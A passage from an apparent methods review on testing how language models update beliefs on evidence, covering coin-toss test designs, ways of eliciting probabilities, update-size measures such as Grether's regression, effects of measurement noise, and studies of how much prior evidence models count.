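A tester can combine exact calculation, ordering and invariance in one test, using the coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. The test pairs each of two shares of heads, 60% and 80%, with each of two sample sizes, 5 and 25 flips. As before, the two possibilities start out equally likely, and the model gives the probability that the coin favours heads.

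| Sample | Heads minus tails | Correct posterior | Model that repeats the share | Conservative model | Model led by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 4 heads in 5 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 15 heads in 25 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 20 heads in 25 | 15 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The last three columns are hypothetical. The conservative model raises every likelihood ratio to the power of one third. The model led by strength starts from the correct answer for 3 heads in 5, then responds to strength and sample size as Tversky and Griffin's students did, with coefficients of 1.0 for strength and 0.17 for sample size.

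Going from 60% to 80% heads should triple the log-odds, and going from 5 tosses to 25 should multiply them by five. The key comparison is between 4 heads in 5 tosses and 15 in 25, because the second sample is better evidence despite its smaller share of heads. The conservative model gets all four numbers wrong but puts these two samples in the right order, because raising every likelihood ratio to the same power can't change their order. The model led by strength ranks 4 in 5 above 15 in 25, and reluctance to state large numbers could not produce that reversal. A test with only the two small samples would not identify a model that just repeats the share of heads.

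To test the effect of presentation as well, the tester writes up each sample twice, once plainly and once vividly, which makes eight prompts. The plain version might read, "In 25 tosses the coin landed heads 15 times." The vivid version might describe the coin slamming down heads fifteen times in front of a stunned crowd, with ten tails in between. Both versions have to give the full counts and state that these were all the tosses. Otherwise the model's answers could reasonably differ, because the vivid account might have left out uneventful tosses. The correct posteriors are the same as before, so any consistent gap between the plain and vivid versions is an effect of style.

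The gap needs to be measured in log-odds. Suppose vivid wording affects a model as much as one extra head, multiplying the odds by 1.5. This raises a probability of 0.60 to 0.69, but it raises 0.998 only to 0.9985, a change that an answer in whole percentages would hide. A tester who compared probabilities would wrongly conclude that style matters only when the evidence is weak. The whole set is also worth repeating with tails in the majority and a question about tails, in case the model prefers saying "heads" or giving high numbers.

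### Getting the belief out of the model

Before choosing a format for the question, the tester has to decide which probability to ask for. After 4 heads in 5, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.77, but the probability that the next toss lands heads is 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.4, or 0.55. A tester who asked about the next toss but expected 0.77 would mistake a correct answer for severe conservatism. Models can also be better at one question than the other. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) gave seven models evidence turn by turn. The larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity, but this did not reliably make them better at predicting what would follow from it.

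To measure a model's belief before and after it sees a piece of evidence, a tester can make two separate calls, in which the model starts afresh each time, or ask both questions in one conversation. Answers from separate calls are often inconsistent. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about related future events and checked for three kinds of inconsistency that allow a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and its only alternative 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a ticket on each. Exactly one ticket will pay 1, so they lose 0.10. When each question had its own chat, more than half of the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and kind of inconsistency. When the questions shared one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30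 for Gemma-4-31B.

That favours a single conversation, but the model's first number is then in its context and may affect the second. Separate calls avoid this but add noise. They also measure the difference between two fresh judgements, one made with the evidence and one without, rather than the revision of an earlier one.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to have it state a number. Another is to look at the probability it assigns to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), for example to "yes" and to "no". A third is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. These measures can disagree even on questions about coins. Kim and colleagues used all three, and the measures disagreed about explanations that reach the right answer by luck, such as a guess or a vague memory. Confidence measured by token probability or by repeated sampling was slightly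 higher with such an explanation than with no evidence, but stated confidence did not change significantly. Whether these models gave credit to a lucky guess therefore depends on the measure.

Token probabilities are especially hard to interpret once a model has written out its reasoning. In one of Jhang's side experiments, gpt-4.1-mini had to give five estimates with weights. In about three quarters of its answers, it seems to have drafted the numbers first and then copied them into the final list. The token probabilities in that list were close to 1, but they measured the model's confidence in copying the numbers correctly.

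Behaviour offers a check on all of these. Akke and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose a series of chemical and biological experiments. The researchers used another model to extract the beliefs expressed in the models' written reasoning, then compared them with the beliefs implied by the models' choices. The correlation was 0.76, though this may be partly because the reasoning often names the choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues (2026) also test stated beliefs against decisions, and separately test whether the beliefs are consistent with each other. They point out that a decision maker can truthfully report inconsistent beliefs, so testing for consistency cannot replace testing beliefs against decisions.

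### Everyday updates, facts and hearsay

Jhang's main study shows how much the choice of question matters when the evidence is ordinary language. It uses δ-SNLI, a collection of sentences people wrote to make a statement about a described scene more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion.

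Jhang used 240 pairs of a premise (the scene) and a hypothesis (the statement), each with one sentence that strengthens the hypothesis and one that weakens it. In separate calls, Jhang asked for the probability of the hypothesis with no extra sentence, with the strengthening sentence, and with the weakening sentence. Either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that" introduced the extra sentence. Jhang asked for a single probability in half of the calls and for five probabilities with weights, which Jhang averaged, in the other half. The main tests covered 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and a particular way of calling it. The models ranged from small open ones such as Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B to gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two models that Jhang ran locally answered all 240 pairs, and the rest answered 120.

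Movement in the expected direction counts as positive, and the score s for each pair is the average over its two sentences. If p₀ is the prior, and p₊ and p₋ are the posteriors after the strengthening and the weakening sentence, then

s = ½ × [(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½ × (p₊ − p₋)

The prior cancels out, so errors in measuring it don't affect the score. A score of 20 points means the model's belief was 40 points higher after the strengthening sentence than after the weakening one.

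All 15 configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. But between 5% and 25% of individual updates went the wrong way, depending on the configuration, and in the two local models 16% to 29% of updates left the number unchanged. Some of this is noise. When Qwen3-8B got the same question twice, its answers differed by 9.6 points on average, and in most configurations about half or more of the reversals were no larger than ten points. Some may also be due to errors in the material, since the people who checked the collection when it was first made judged about 9% of the weakening sentences to be strengthening ones.

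In 13 of the 15 configurations, "someone said" produced less movement than "you learned", by 2 to 9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, where the difference was too small to be sure of, and Qwen3.5-4B, where "someone said" produced slightly more movement. Less movement is the correct response, because an anonymous remark is weaker evidence than an established fact. But in all seven configurations that Jhang ran locally or through command-line tools, more updates also went the wrong way after hearsay than after a stated fact. One scene shows two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence says the players are ten years old. A smaller Gemma model's belief fell from 80% to 0% with "you learned", but rose to 100% with "someone said". Dismissing an absurd rumour is sensible, but doing so should have left the belief near 80%. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may hint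 that the speaker has doubts, or may lead the model to reason about the speaker instead of the claim.

Comparing one estimate with five addresses *ceiling effects*. A model that already answers 100% cannot go higher, so further support seems to have no effect on it. In the same seven configurations, 14% to 42% of single estimates were at most 5% or at least 95%. Rounding also hides small changes further from the ends of the scale. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 should move a belief from 90% to 91.5%, but a model that answers in multiples of five percentage points will report no change.

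Asking for five weighted estimates reduced the share of extreme answers in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In some models it also made the updates smaller. OLMo-2-7B went from 42% extreme answers to 5%, but its average movement fell from 20 points to 6. Jhang detected no loss of movement in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Averaging explains part of the loss. In an analysis devised after the results were in, the estimate with the highest weight moved more than the weighted average in 14 of the 15 configurations. Fewer extreme answers are therefore not a sign of better beliefs. A format that pulls every answer towards the middle would also make a model look less swayed by vivid wording, because the model would move less in response to anything.

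Having the model reason briefly before giving a single estimate may be a better compromise. In a side test on two small OpenAI models, two to four sentences of reasoning reduced extreme answers and made changes in the estimate after strengthening sentences easier to distinguish from those after weakening sentences, slightly in one model and clearly in the other.

None of this shows whether the models moved too much or too little. The collection records only the direction in which each sentence should move a model's answer, and Jhang explicitly makes no claim about the right size. On the same 120 pairs, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort moved 28 points and gpt-oss-120b moved 18. Gemini may be overreacting, gpt-oss may be underreacting, or both may be wrong in the same direction. The hearsay result has the same limit. A discount of three points for an anonymous remark is about right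 if people who make such remarks are nearly always truthful, and far too small if they are often mistaken. The prompts gave the models no way to know which is the case.

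## Calculating the size of an update

A tester can measure the size of an update with several formulas, which can give different results for the same answers. Logarithms below are natural unless the unit is decibans.

### The ratio to the justified change

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.60, then raises it to 0.90 after a source that is right 80% of the time reports that the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the odds should rise from 1.5 to 6, which makes the correct posterior 0.857.

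The most direct measure divides the change that the model made by the change it should have made. In log-odds,

ratio = (log-odds after − log-odds before) / log likelihood ratio

The model's odds went from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6, when they should have risen by a factor of 4. In log-odds, the ratio of the actual update to the correct one is log 6 / log 4, or 1.29. In probability, the model moved by 0.30 when it should have moved by 0.257, so the ratio is only 1.17. Saying that a model "over-updates by 29%" therefore means little unless the author names the scale.

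Log-odds are usually the better scale for measuring an update, because the same evidence then justifies the same change whatever the prior. But they magnify the gap between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, which may not matter to anyone using the answer.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then showed them an answer from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. For each question, the researchers divided the observed change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule gives, with both changes measured in probability.

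When an adviser is right only half the time, the justified change is zero, so the ratio of actual to justified change is undefined. If the adviser is only slightly more accurate, small errors can distort the ratio. For example, if a model is 90% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy agrees, its confidence should rise to 93.1%. A three-point error in the model's reported confidence can then double the ratio or reduce it almost to zero. If an adviser with 90% accuracy disagrees instead, confidence should fall to 50%, and the same error changes the ratio by less than 0.08.

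Averaging the ratios of actual to justified movement can be badly misleading. Suppose one piece of evidence justifies a move of 1 point and another a move of 30 points, and the model moves 6 and 24. The ratios are 6 and 0.8, and their average of 3.4 suggests extreme overreaction. But the model moved 30 points in total when 31 were justified, a ratio of 0.97. A least-squares line through the origin has a slope of 0.81, which suggests underreaction. The model overreacts to the weak evidence and underreacts to the strong evidence, which a tester can see only by reporting the two separately.

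The calculated size of an update also depends on how the model's belief is measured. Kumaran and colleagues took confidence from token probabilities. For the model Gemma 3 12B, they divided the log-odds by 3.3, the number that best matched its confidence to its accuracy on 40,000 questions, so raw odds of 97 to 1 became 4 to 1. They chose this number using the models' first answers, then also applied it to the answers after advice. If the right number is different after advice, the calculated size of every update is wrong.

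Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, used a version of the ratio in an experiment on 118 people. Participants saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for long enough to count them. The computer picked a square at random, and a test that was 60% or 80% accurate indicated its colour. Participants gave the probability that the square was white before and after seeing the test result. Chan and colleagues calculated how far each person overshot the Bayesian posterior, then divided by the size of the Bayesian update. A score of 0 means the update was correct, −1 means the person didn't update, and a score below −1 means they updated in the wrong direction.

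The average was −0.49 after the brief view and −0.74 after the long one, when people had time to count. An average of −0.74 corresponds to moving about a quarter as far as they should have, but it does not describe a typical person. About 35% of the participants never changed their answer in the long-view condition, and about 27% of all updates in the experiment went the wrong way.

### Separate weights for the prior and the evidence

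With a single ratio, a mistake in using the prior looks like a mistake in reading the evidence. Grether's regression separates the two:

log-odds after = α × log likelihood ratio + β × log-odds before

This is the same as raising the likelihood ratio to the power α and the prior odds to the power β. In Bayes' rule, both exponents are 1. An α below 1 means underreacting to the evidence, and a β below 1 means underweighting the prior, which is called base-rate neglect.

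A model with α = 1 and β = 0.5 that starts at 0.90, or odds of 9, combines new evidence with odds of 3 instead. A supporting report from the 80% source takes it to odds of 12, or 0.92, when the correct answer is 0.97. An opposing report takes it to odds of 3/4, or 0.43, when the correct answer is 0.69. In log-odds, the ratio from the last section is 0.21 for the supporting report and 1.79 for the opposing one. The model gives both reports the correct weight but gives its prior half the weight it should. Someone who looked only at the ratios would wrongly conclude that it largely ignores supporting evidence and overreacts to opposing evidence.

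A low β might therefore contribute to an asymmetry that Kumaran and colleagues report, in which opposing advice had too much influence compared with agreeing advice. Their condition where the model gets no advice is a useful check, because any consistent drift towards 0.5 there can't be a response to evidence.

To estimate both exponents, the tester has to vary the prior and the evidence independently. If every problem has a prior of 0.50, as in the crossed design with coins, the prior log-odds are always zero, so the data contain no information about β. Adding a constant to the equation also helps, because it absorbs any general preference for high or low answers.

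Chan and colleagues estimated an α of 0.35 and a β of 0.76 after the brief view of the grid, and 0.24 and 0.88 after the long one. People gave too little weight to both the test and the prior, but they gave the prior more weight after the long view.

Their results also show a weakness of the regression, which assumes the same α for evidence of every strength. After the brief view, α was 0.63 for the test with 60% accuracy and 0.33 for the test with 80%, which fits Augenblick and colleagues' finding that people underreact more to stronger signals. The combined estimate of 0.35 is close to the figure for the stronger test because least squares weights each observation by the square of its log likelihood ratio, so a result from the 80% test counts almost twelve times as much as one from the 60% test. Applying the combined estimate to weak evidence would understate α by nearly a factor of two.

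A fitted exponent describes a pattern in the answers, and the pattern may change with the prompt. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tests whether models can follow Grether's rule when asked to, using simulated trials with a prosecution and a defence. The larger models' inferences shifted substantially as the exponents changed.

### Judging updates by outcomes

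A tester can use real outcomes to check the size of a model's updates, as well as its final probabilities, by recording the model's belief before and after each piece of evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues did this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). They gave models hypotheses from three fields of biology and, for each hypothesis, up to 16 related experimental results, one at a time. The models stated a probability after every result, and the researchers knew from a separate experiment whether each hypothesis had held up.

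If a model's updates are the right size, then raising the odds of some hypotheses by a factor of 4 should mean that those hypotheses have four times the odds of being true, compared with hypotheses that started at the same probability and stayed there. Igoe and colleagues sorted each model's updates into five groups, from the largest decreases to the largest increases, and also into five bands by starting belief. Within each band, they compared the odds of truth in each group with the odds in the group whose updates were closest to zero. They then combined the bands. For each group this gives x, the average update relative to the near-zero group, and ψ, the log of the ratio between the odds of truth. The summary is the slope of a line through the origin:

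slope = Σxψ / Σx²

Suppose a model leaves some hypotheses at 0.50 and raises others from 0.50 to 0.80. Half of the first group turn out to be true, and two thirds of the second group do. The model multiplied the odds for the second group by 4 but should have multiplied them by only 2, so the slope is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. Multiplying every log-odds update by this slope would correct the model on average, and here it would turn 0.80 into 0.67.

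A slope below 1 means over-updating, whereas an α below 1 in Grether's regression means under-updating. The meaning is reversed because the model's update is now the predictor. Igoe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model they tested.

The formula gives large updates most of the influence. A group with an average update of 10 decibans counts 25 times as much as one with an average of 2, so a model could overreact badly to weak evidence and still have a slope near 1. The calculation also leaves out updates of exactly zero, which made up 1% of one model's updates and 68% of another's, so a model that ignored most results and responded correctly to the rest could get a perfect slope.

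Each field supplied 4,096 updates per model, but these came from only 256 hypotheses, and all 16 updates on a hypothesis share one outcome. They therefore provide less information than 4,096 independent updates would. Igoe and colleagues account for this by resampling whole hypotheses when they calculate their margins of error.

### Comparing updates with the model's own likelihoods

Filbry and colleagues judged a model's answers in Twenty Questions by the model's own likelihoods. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) applied the same standard to updates, using token probabilities. In one example, the two competing claims are "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and the same sentence with William Shakespeare, and the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers". The likelihood is the probability the model gives to the words "social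 observers" after each claim. The prior comes from the probability of each author's name without the evidence, and the posterior comes from its probability with the evidence.

For claims c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the quantities are

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Imran and colleagues calculated the *Bayesian coherence coefficient*, the correlation between expected and observed updates, over 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and preceding conversation. A perfectly consistent model scores 1, but so does a model that always updates exactly a tenth as far as its own likelihoods imply, because multiplying all the updates by the same number doesn't change the correlation.

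To measure the size of updates, the tester needs the slope of observed updates on expected ones. This slope equals the correlation times the spread of the observed updates, divided by the spread of the expected ones. Imran and colleagues report the correlation and slope for ten models. The correlations range from 0.48 to 0.74, but the slopes only from 0.30 to 0.48. A larger GPT-2 model had a higher correlation than a smaller one but a lower slope.

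They preferred a correlation because a model can score perfectly on their alternative, the average squared gap between expected and observed updates, without updating at all. If a model gives every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates are both zero, and so is its error. That is a good reason not to rely on the error alone, but the correlation still doesn't measure the size of an update. Reporting the slope as well would take no extra work.

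Rank correlation is an even worse measure of size because it compares only the order of the updates. Suppose three pieces of evidence justify log-odds changes of 0.2, 1 and 3. A model that moves by 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3 has a rank correlation of 1. So does a model that moves by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, although it responds almost identically to weak and strong evidence. The second model's ordinary correlation is still 0.97. Rank correlation does suit the question Igoe and colleagues used it for, which was whether models make larger updates on evidence that experts consider more relevant. They treated the size of the updates as a separate question.

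Correlating posteriors instead of updates is an even weaker test. If the priors vary widely and the evidence is weak, a model could get a high correlation by repeating its prior every time. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, for example, reports moderate correlations between large models' beliefs and Bayesian posteriors.

### Worth in observations

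All these measures quantify how far a piece of evidence moves a belief. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much the existing belief counts when new evidence arrives.

Their task uses a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the outset. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After m more tosses with j heads, it is (k + j + 1)/(n + m + 2), so the old and new tosses count in the proportion n to m. To find the proportion a model uses, Li and colleagues vary the share of heads in the old tosses, π, and in the new ones, κ, and fit the equation

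answer = c + aπ + Sκ

Here a is the influence of the old evidence and S the influence of the new. The belief's *worth in observations* is

w = m × a/S

With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal observer has a = 64/82, or 0.78, and S = 16/82, or 0.195. This gives w = 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64, the true number of old tosses. A model with a = 0.40 and S = 0.32 has w = 20, so it treats 64 tosses as if they were 20. This is realistic, since Li and colleagues found values from 20 to 53 for a written-out record of 64 tosses.

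Suppose 48 of the 64 old tosses were heads, but only 4 of the 16 new ones. The ideal observer's estimate falls from 0.74 to 0.65. The model with w = 20 gives 0.52, assuming it gives 0.50 when half of the old tosses and half of the new ones are heads.

Because w is a ratio, a general tendency to avoid extreme answers does not affect it. If a model halves every deviation from 0.5, both a and S are half as large and w is still 64. This lets a tester separate the two faults, but a model can have exactly the right w and still update only half as much as it should, so the tester should also report a and S.

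The ratio becomes unstable when the model barely responds to the new tosses. If a is 0.40 and S is 0.02, w is 320, but with a margin of error of 0.02 on S, w could be anywhere from 160 to infinity. Li and colleagues describe a belief as "not revised" when the margin of error on S includes zero or w is over 1,000. A very small a also makes w unreliable. One model's answers hardly followed the old record even before the new tosses arrived, so Li and colleagues mark the w for that case as doubtful.

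### Answers of 0% and 100%

Models often give probabilities of 0 or 1, which have infinite log-odds. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models estimated which of them was the doctor and what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery. In 99–100% of trials they put the percentage for nurses at 0. This made the likelihood ratio infinite, so the only posterior consistent with their estimates was a 100% probability that the person who performed surgery was the doctor.

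Suppose a model starts at 50%, should move to 100%, and answers 95%. In probability, it has moved 90% as far as it should. In log-odds, the correct update is infinite, so a tester has to replace 100% with a lower number. The ratio of the model's update to the correct one is then 0.43 if the tester uses 99.9% and 0.64 if the tester uses 99%. Choosing 99% raises the ratio by about half, even though the model's answers are the same.

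Igoe and colleagues limit probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%. A jump from 50% to 100% therefore counts as 30 decibans, whereas with an upper limit of 99% it would count as 20. Since large updates have the most influence on their slope, the choice of limits could matter a good deal for a model that often claims certainty.

Chan and colleagues dropped observations with undefined logarithms from their regression, which left 2,093 of 2,360. This excludes the most extreme overreactions, such as going from 60% to 100% after a test with 80% accuracy, and makes the group look more cautious than it was.

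Vitali and Banaji switched to rank-based statistical tests, which tolerate extreme values. These tests can show that stated posteriors are consistently below the calculated ones, but not how far below in log-odds. They also found that all 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when it gave the likelihoods first, while the median was 95% when it gave the posterior first. Asking for likelihoods first may therefore create some of the consistency that the test is supposed to measure.

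### How noise distorts a slope

Noise made Akke and colleagues' simulated Bayesian fail the movement test, and it can also distort a regression. A correct model may then appear to move too little or too much, depending on which regression the tester runs. The argument below is statistical and would apply to any instrument or respondent.

Suppose half of the evidence justifies a log-odds change of +1 and the other half a change of −1. The tester can measure updates only with an error, which is also +1 or −1 at random. Four cases are equally common:

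| Justified change | Error | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose a model updates exactly as it should, but the tester calculates the expected updates from noisy likelihoods. The model moves +1 where the tester expects +2, and −1 where the tester expects −2. The slope of observed on expected updates is then 0.5, so the model appears to under-update.

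Now suppose the error is in the model's stated probabilities, with real outcomes as the standard. Where the model appears to update by +2, the outcomes justify only +1. The slope of outcomes on updates is again 0.5, but here it means the model over-updates.

In general, noise in the predicting variable multiplies a slope by

variance of true updates / (variance of true updates + variance of noise)

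which is one half when the two variances are equal. Noise in the other variable does no such harm. If the tester knows the justified changes exactly and only the model's answers are noisy, a justified change of +1 goes with measured changes of +2 and 0, which average +1, and the slope is 1 as it should be.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem because they choose the shares of heads themselves and so know them exactly. Grether's regression also avoids it when the experimenter states the prior and the accuracy of the source. When people or models have to report their own priors, errors in those reports make β too low, so a respondent who uses the prior correctly appears to neglect it. Chan and colleagues corrected for this with the true share of white squares, which is related to a person's reported prior but not to errors in reporting it. In essence, they measured how much posteriors rose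 with the true share and divided that by how much reported priors rose with it.

Imran and colleagues make no correction, although their expected updates are probably noisy. Token probabilities don't vary from run to run as sampled answers do, but the probability of an exact sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning. A model may assign a low probability to "social observers" after one author's name for reasons unrelated to taste in books. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes where the evidence text was less probable, as one would expect if long or unusual texts gave noisier likelihoods, but they did not test this explanation.

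Their figures do give a rough upper limit on the true slope. If the noise in expected updates and the noise in observed updates are independent of each other and of the true updates, the true slope is at most the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation. For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this is 0.457/0.739², or 0.84. The limit is below 1 for eight of the ten models, so noise of this kind could explain much of their apparent under-updating but not all of it. For the other two, the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models, noise could explain all of it.

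Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that noise exaggerates over-updating in their results. In this part of their study, each model that writes out its probability did so only once per question. One model they trained produces its probability without random sampling, and its slope was still only 0.41, so sampling noise is not necessary for the result. How much it contributes for the other models is unknown. A tester could find out by asking every question twice, grouping the updates by the first set of answers, and calculating each group's average update from the second set. In the example above, the updates that measured +2 the first time would average +1 the second time, and the slope would return to 1.

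Whether to remove the noise depends on the purpose of the calculation. Someone who asks a model once and acts on the answer is acting on the noise too, so the over-updating is real for that person.

Noise can also cause real under-updating if it affects how the evidence is perceived, much as in Augenblick and colleagues' explanation of people's errors. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) proves that an observer who allows for such noise stays closer to the starting belief, whatever the observation, if the noise is additive and symmetric and the prior is symmetric and log-concave, as a bell curve is. Without symmetry, an observer who reasons correctly may overreact or even move the opposite way. Averaging many answers from a model removes random error in the answers, but it would not remove this under-updating.

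## Testing whether the amount of evidence counts

Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses, and another has landed heads 20 times in 40. If every probability of heads was considered equally likely before any tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins. If each coin then lands heads once more, the estimate should rise to 0.60 for the first coin but only to 0.51 for the second, because the new toss is a much larger share of the first coin's evidence. How much a model changes its estimate after a new toss therefore shows whether it takes account of the number of earlier tosses.

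Li and colleagues built their 2026 study on this fact. They measure a belief by how many observations it is worth, so a belief based on 64 old tosses should count as much as 64 new ones. This holds even for someone who starts out suspecting that most coins are fair, at least if the suspicion follows a beta distribution, the usual curve for an unknown proportion.

### The same tosses as a record and as a count

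Li and colleagues tested nine open models, ranging in size from Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) to Qwen3.5-397B (397 billion). In each prompt, they told the model that a coin has an unknown but fixed probability of heads, then presented the old tosses as either a record or a summary. A record lists the tosses in order as Hs and Ts. A summary gives only the totals, such as 27 heads and 37 tails in 64 tosses. Both forms provide the same evidence, because the order of the tosses gives no information about the bias of a fixed coin.

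Sixteen new tosses, with either 4 or 12 heads, follow on a separate line. Without writing out any reasoning, the model then answers either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely the next toss is to land heads, as a percentage. Both questions have the same correct numerical answer.

The simplest comparison uses records and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other. An ideal observer's estimate would then be about 10 points higher after 12 new heads than after 4. On the next-toss question, Qwen3-32B came very close to this gap with both records and summaries. For Gemma-3-27B, the gap was 15 points after a record and 24 after a summary. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was 11 points after a record and only 4 after a summary. In five of the six models that Li and colleagues ran on their own machines, estimates that started out the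 same moved clearly differently after a record than after a summary.

This is what 64 old tosses were worth in each model:

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 (doubtful) | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
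| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models treated every record as worth less than the correct 64, with values between 20 and 53, so they gave up old evidence too easily when it came as a list. The values they gave summaries ranged from 9 to 151. Larger models did no better, with values off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest models and 2.1 in the six with up to 32 billion parameters. On the next-toss question, the largest models treated records and summaries alike, but they gave both no more than half of the correct worth.

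A more direct test is to change the amount of evidence. When the total in a summary goes from 8 tosses to 64, the summary's worth should rise eightfold. In the three smallest models, the change ranged from a 30% fall to a 3.5-fold rise on the question about the next 100 tosses, and was even smaller on the next-toss question. Llama-3.1-8B treated a summary of 8 tosses as worth 71 tosses and a summary of 64 as worth 52, a difference well within the margin of error. Two of the mid-sized models did respond to the total. The summary's worth rose fivefold in Qwen3-32B and fifteenfold in Qwen3.8-27B, which treated 8 tosses as 14 and 64 as about 200.

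### Sensitivity to layout and to the question

The question a model is asked should not affect how firmly it holds a belief, but it had a large effect. Qwen3-32B treated a summary of 64 tosses as 128 when asked about the next 100 tosses and as 42 when asked about the next toss. The difference was even greater when the prompt gave no tosses, only a probability of heads reported by some source. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the reported probability at all when asked about the next 100 tosses, but treated the report as 54 observations when asked about the next toss. How much such a report should count depends on how far the source can be trusted, and the question doesn't change that.

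The layout of the evidence also affected how much it counted. Sixteen new tosses moved the estimates about twice as far when the prompt gave them as totals as when it listed them. Li and colleagues also measured the probability a model gives H as the next symbol. In Llama-3.1-8B, sixteen new tosses moved this probability nearly twice as far as they should have when they started a new line, but did not move it at all when they continued the line of the old record. In Qwen3.8-27B, splitting a record of 64 tosses into eight labelled sessions reduced its worth from 28 to 9.

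Some of the figures in the table are averages of very different answers. After a summary and sixteen new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the old proportion in 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses. If a model did this three quarters of the time and combined all the tosses correctly the rest of the time, its average answers would imply a worth of about 310. Qwen3-235B's figure was only 100, so when it did use the new tosses, it must usually have given them too much influence. The figure of 100 is therefore a misleading measure of how firmly the model held a belief, because it averages answers that ignored the new tosses with answers that mostly overreacted to them.

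### Writing out the counts

Three of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, also answered the next-toss question after reasoning in writing. Without reasoning, a record of 64 tosses was worth 17 to 30 tosses in these models, and a summary was worth 16 to 107. With reasoning, the record and the summary were each worth 58 to 67, and 16 tosses were worth 15 or 16.

In their written reasoning, the models added the old and new counts and calculated a single proportion from the total in 94–99% of cases after new tosses. Their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% instead of the correct 42%. Qwen3.8-27B's final answer matched its own count in 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount changed the result.

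Counting is therefore the weak step. After a record of 64 tosses and sixteen new ones, 64–79% of the reasoned answers were exactly right, compared with 94–99% after a summary. The models also used two to three times as much text to work through the records as the summaries. Longer lists are likely to be even harder. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026), which has models answer questions about collections of social media posts, reports that numerical errors grew in every model once a collection passed 500 items.

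Li and colleagues put the same coin problems to three proprietary models. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, counted a record of 64 tosses as 67 to 72 tosses, but a summary as only 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon counted both forms as 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5 counted both as 66, but its reasoning cannot be switched off, and it reasoned before nearly every answer. All three did much better than Qwen3-235B, which, with the same prompt format, counted a record as 16 to 18 tosses and a summary as 44 to 103. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because the proprietary models' sizes are not public and their replies don't show whether they did any hidden calculation.

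### An answer without the evidence behind it

Li and colleagues propose that a model rereads the text and makes a new estimate each time it answers, rather than keeping a running total of the evidence behind a belief. How firmly it holds the belief depends on what it recovers from that rereading. On this account, a model that answers directly after a summary picks up the proportion of heads but can easily miss the number of tosses. Written reasoning helps because it puts the total into the text in a form that the model then uses.

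Rereading is reasonable, since a careful person with a list of tosses would do the same, but these models err by recovering different amounts of evidence from equivalent texts. This matters for systems that summarize long conversations to save space. A summary may leave the model's current answer unchanged but affect how readily the model revises it later.

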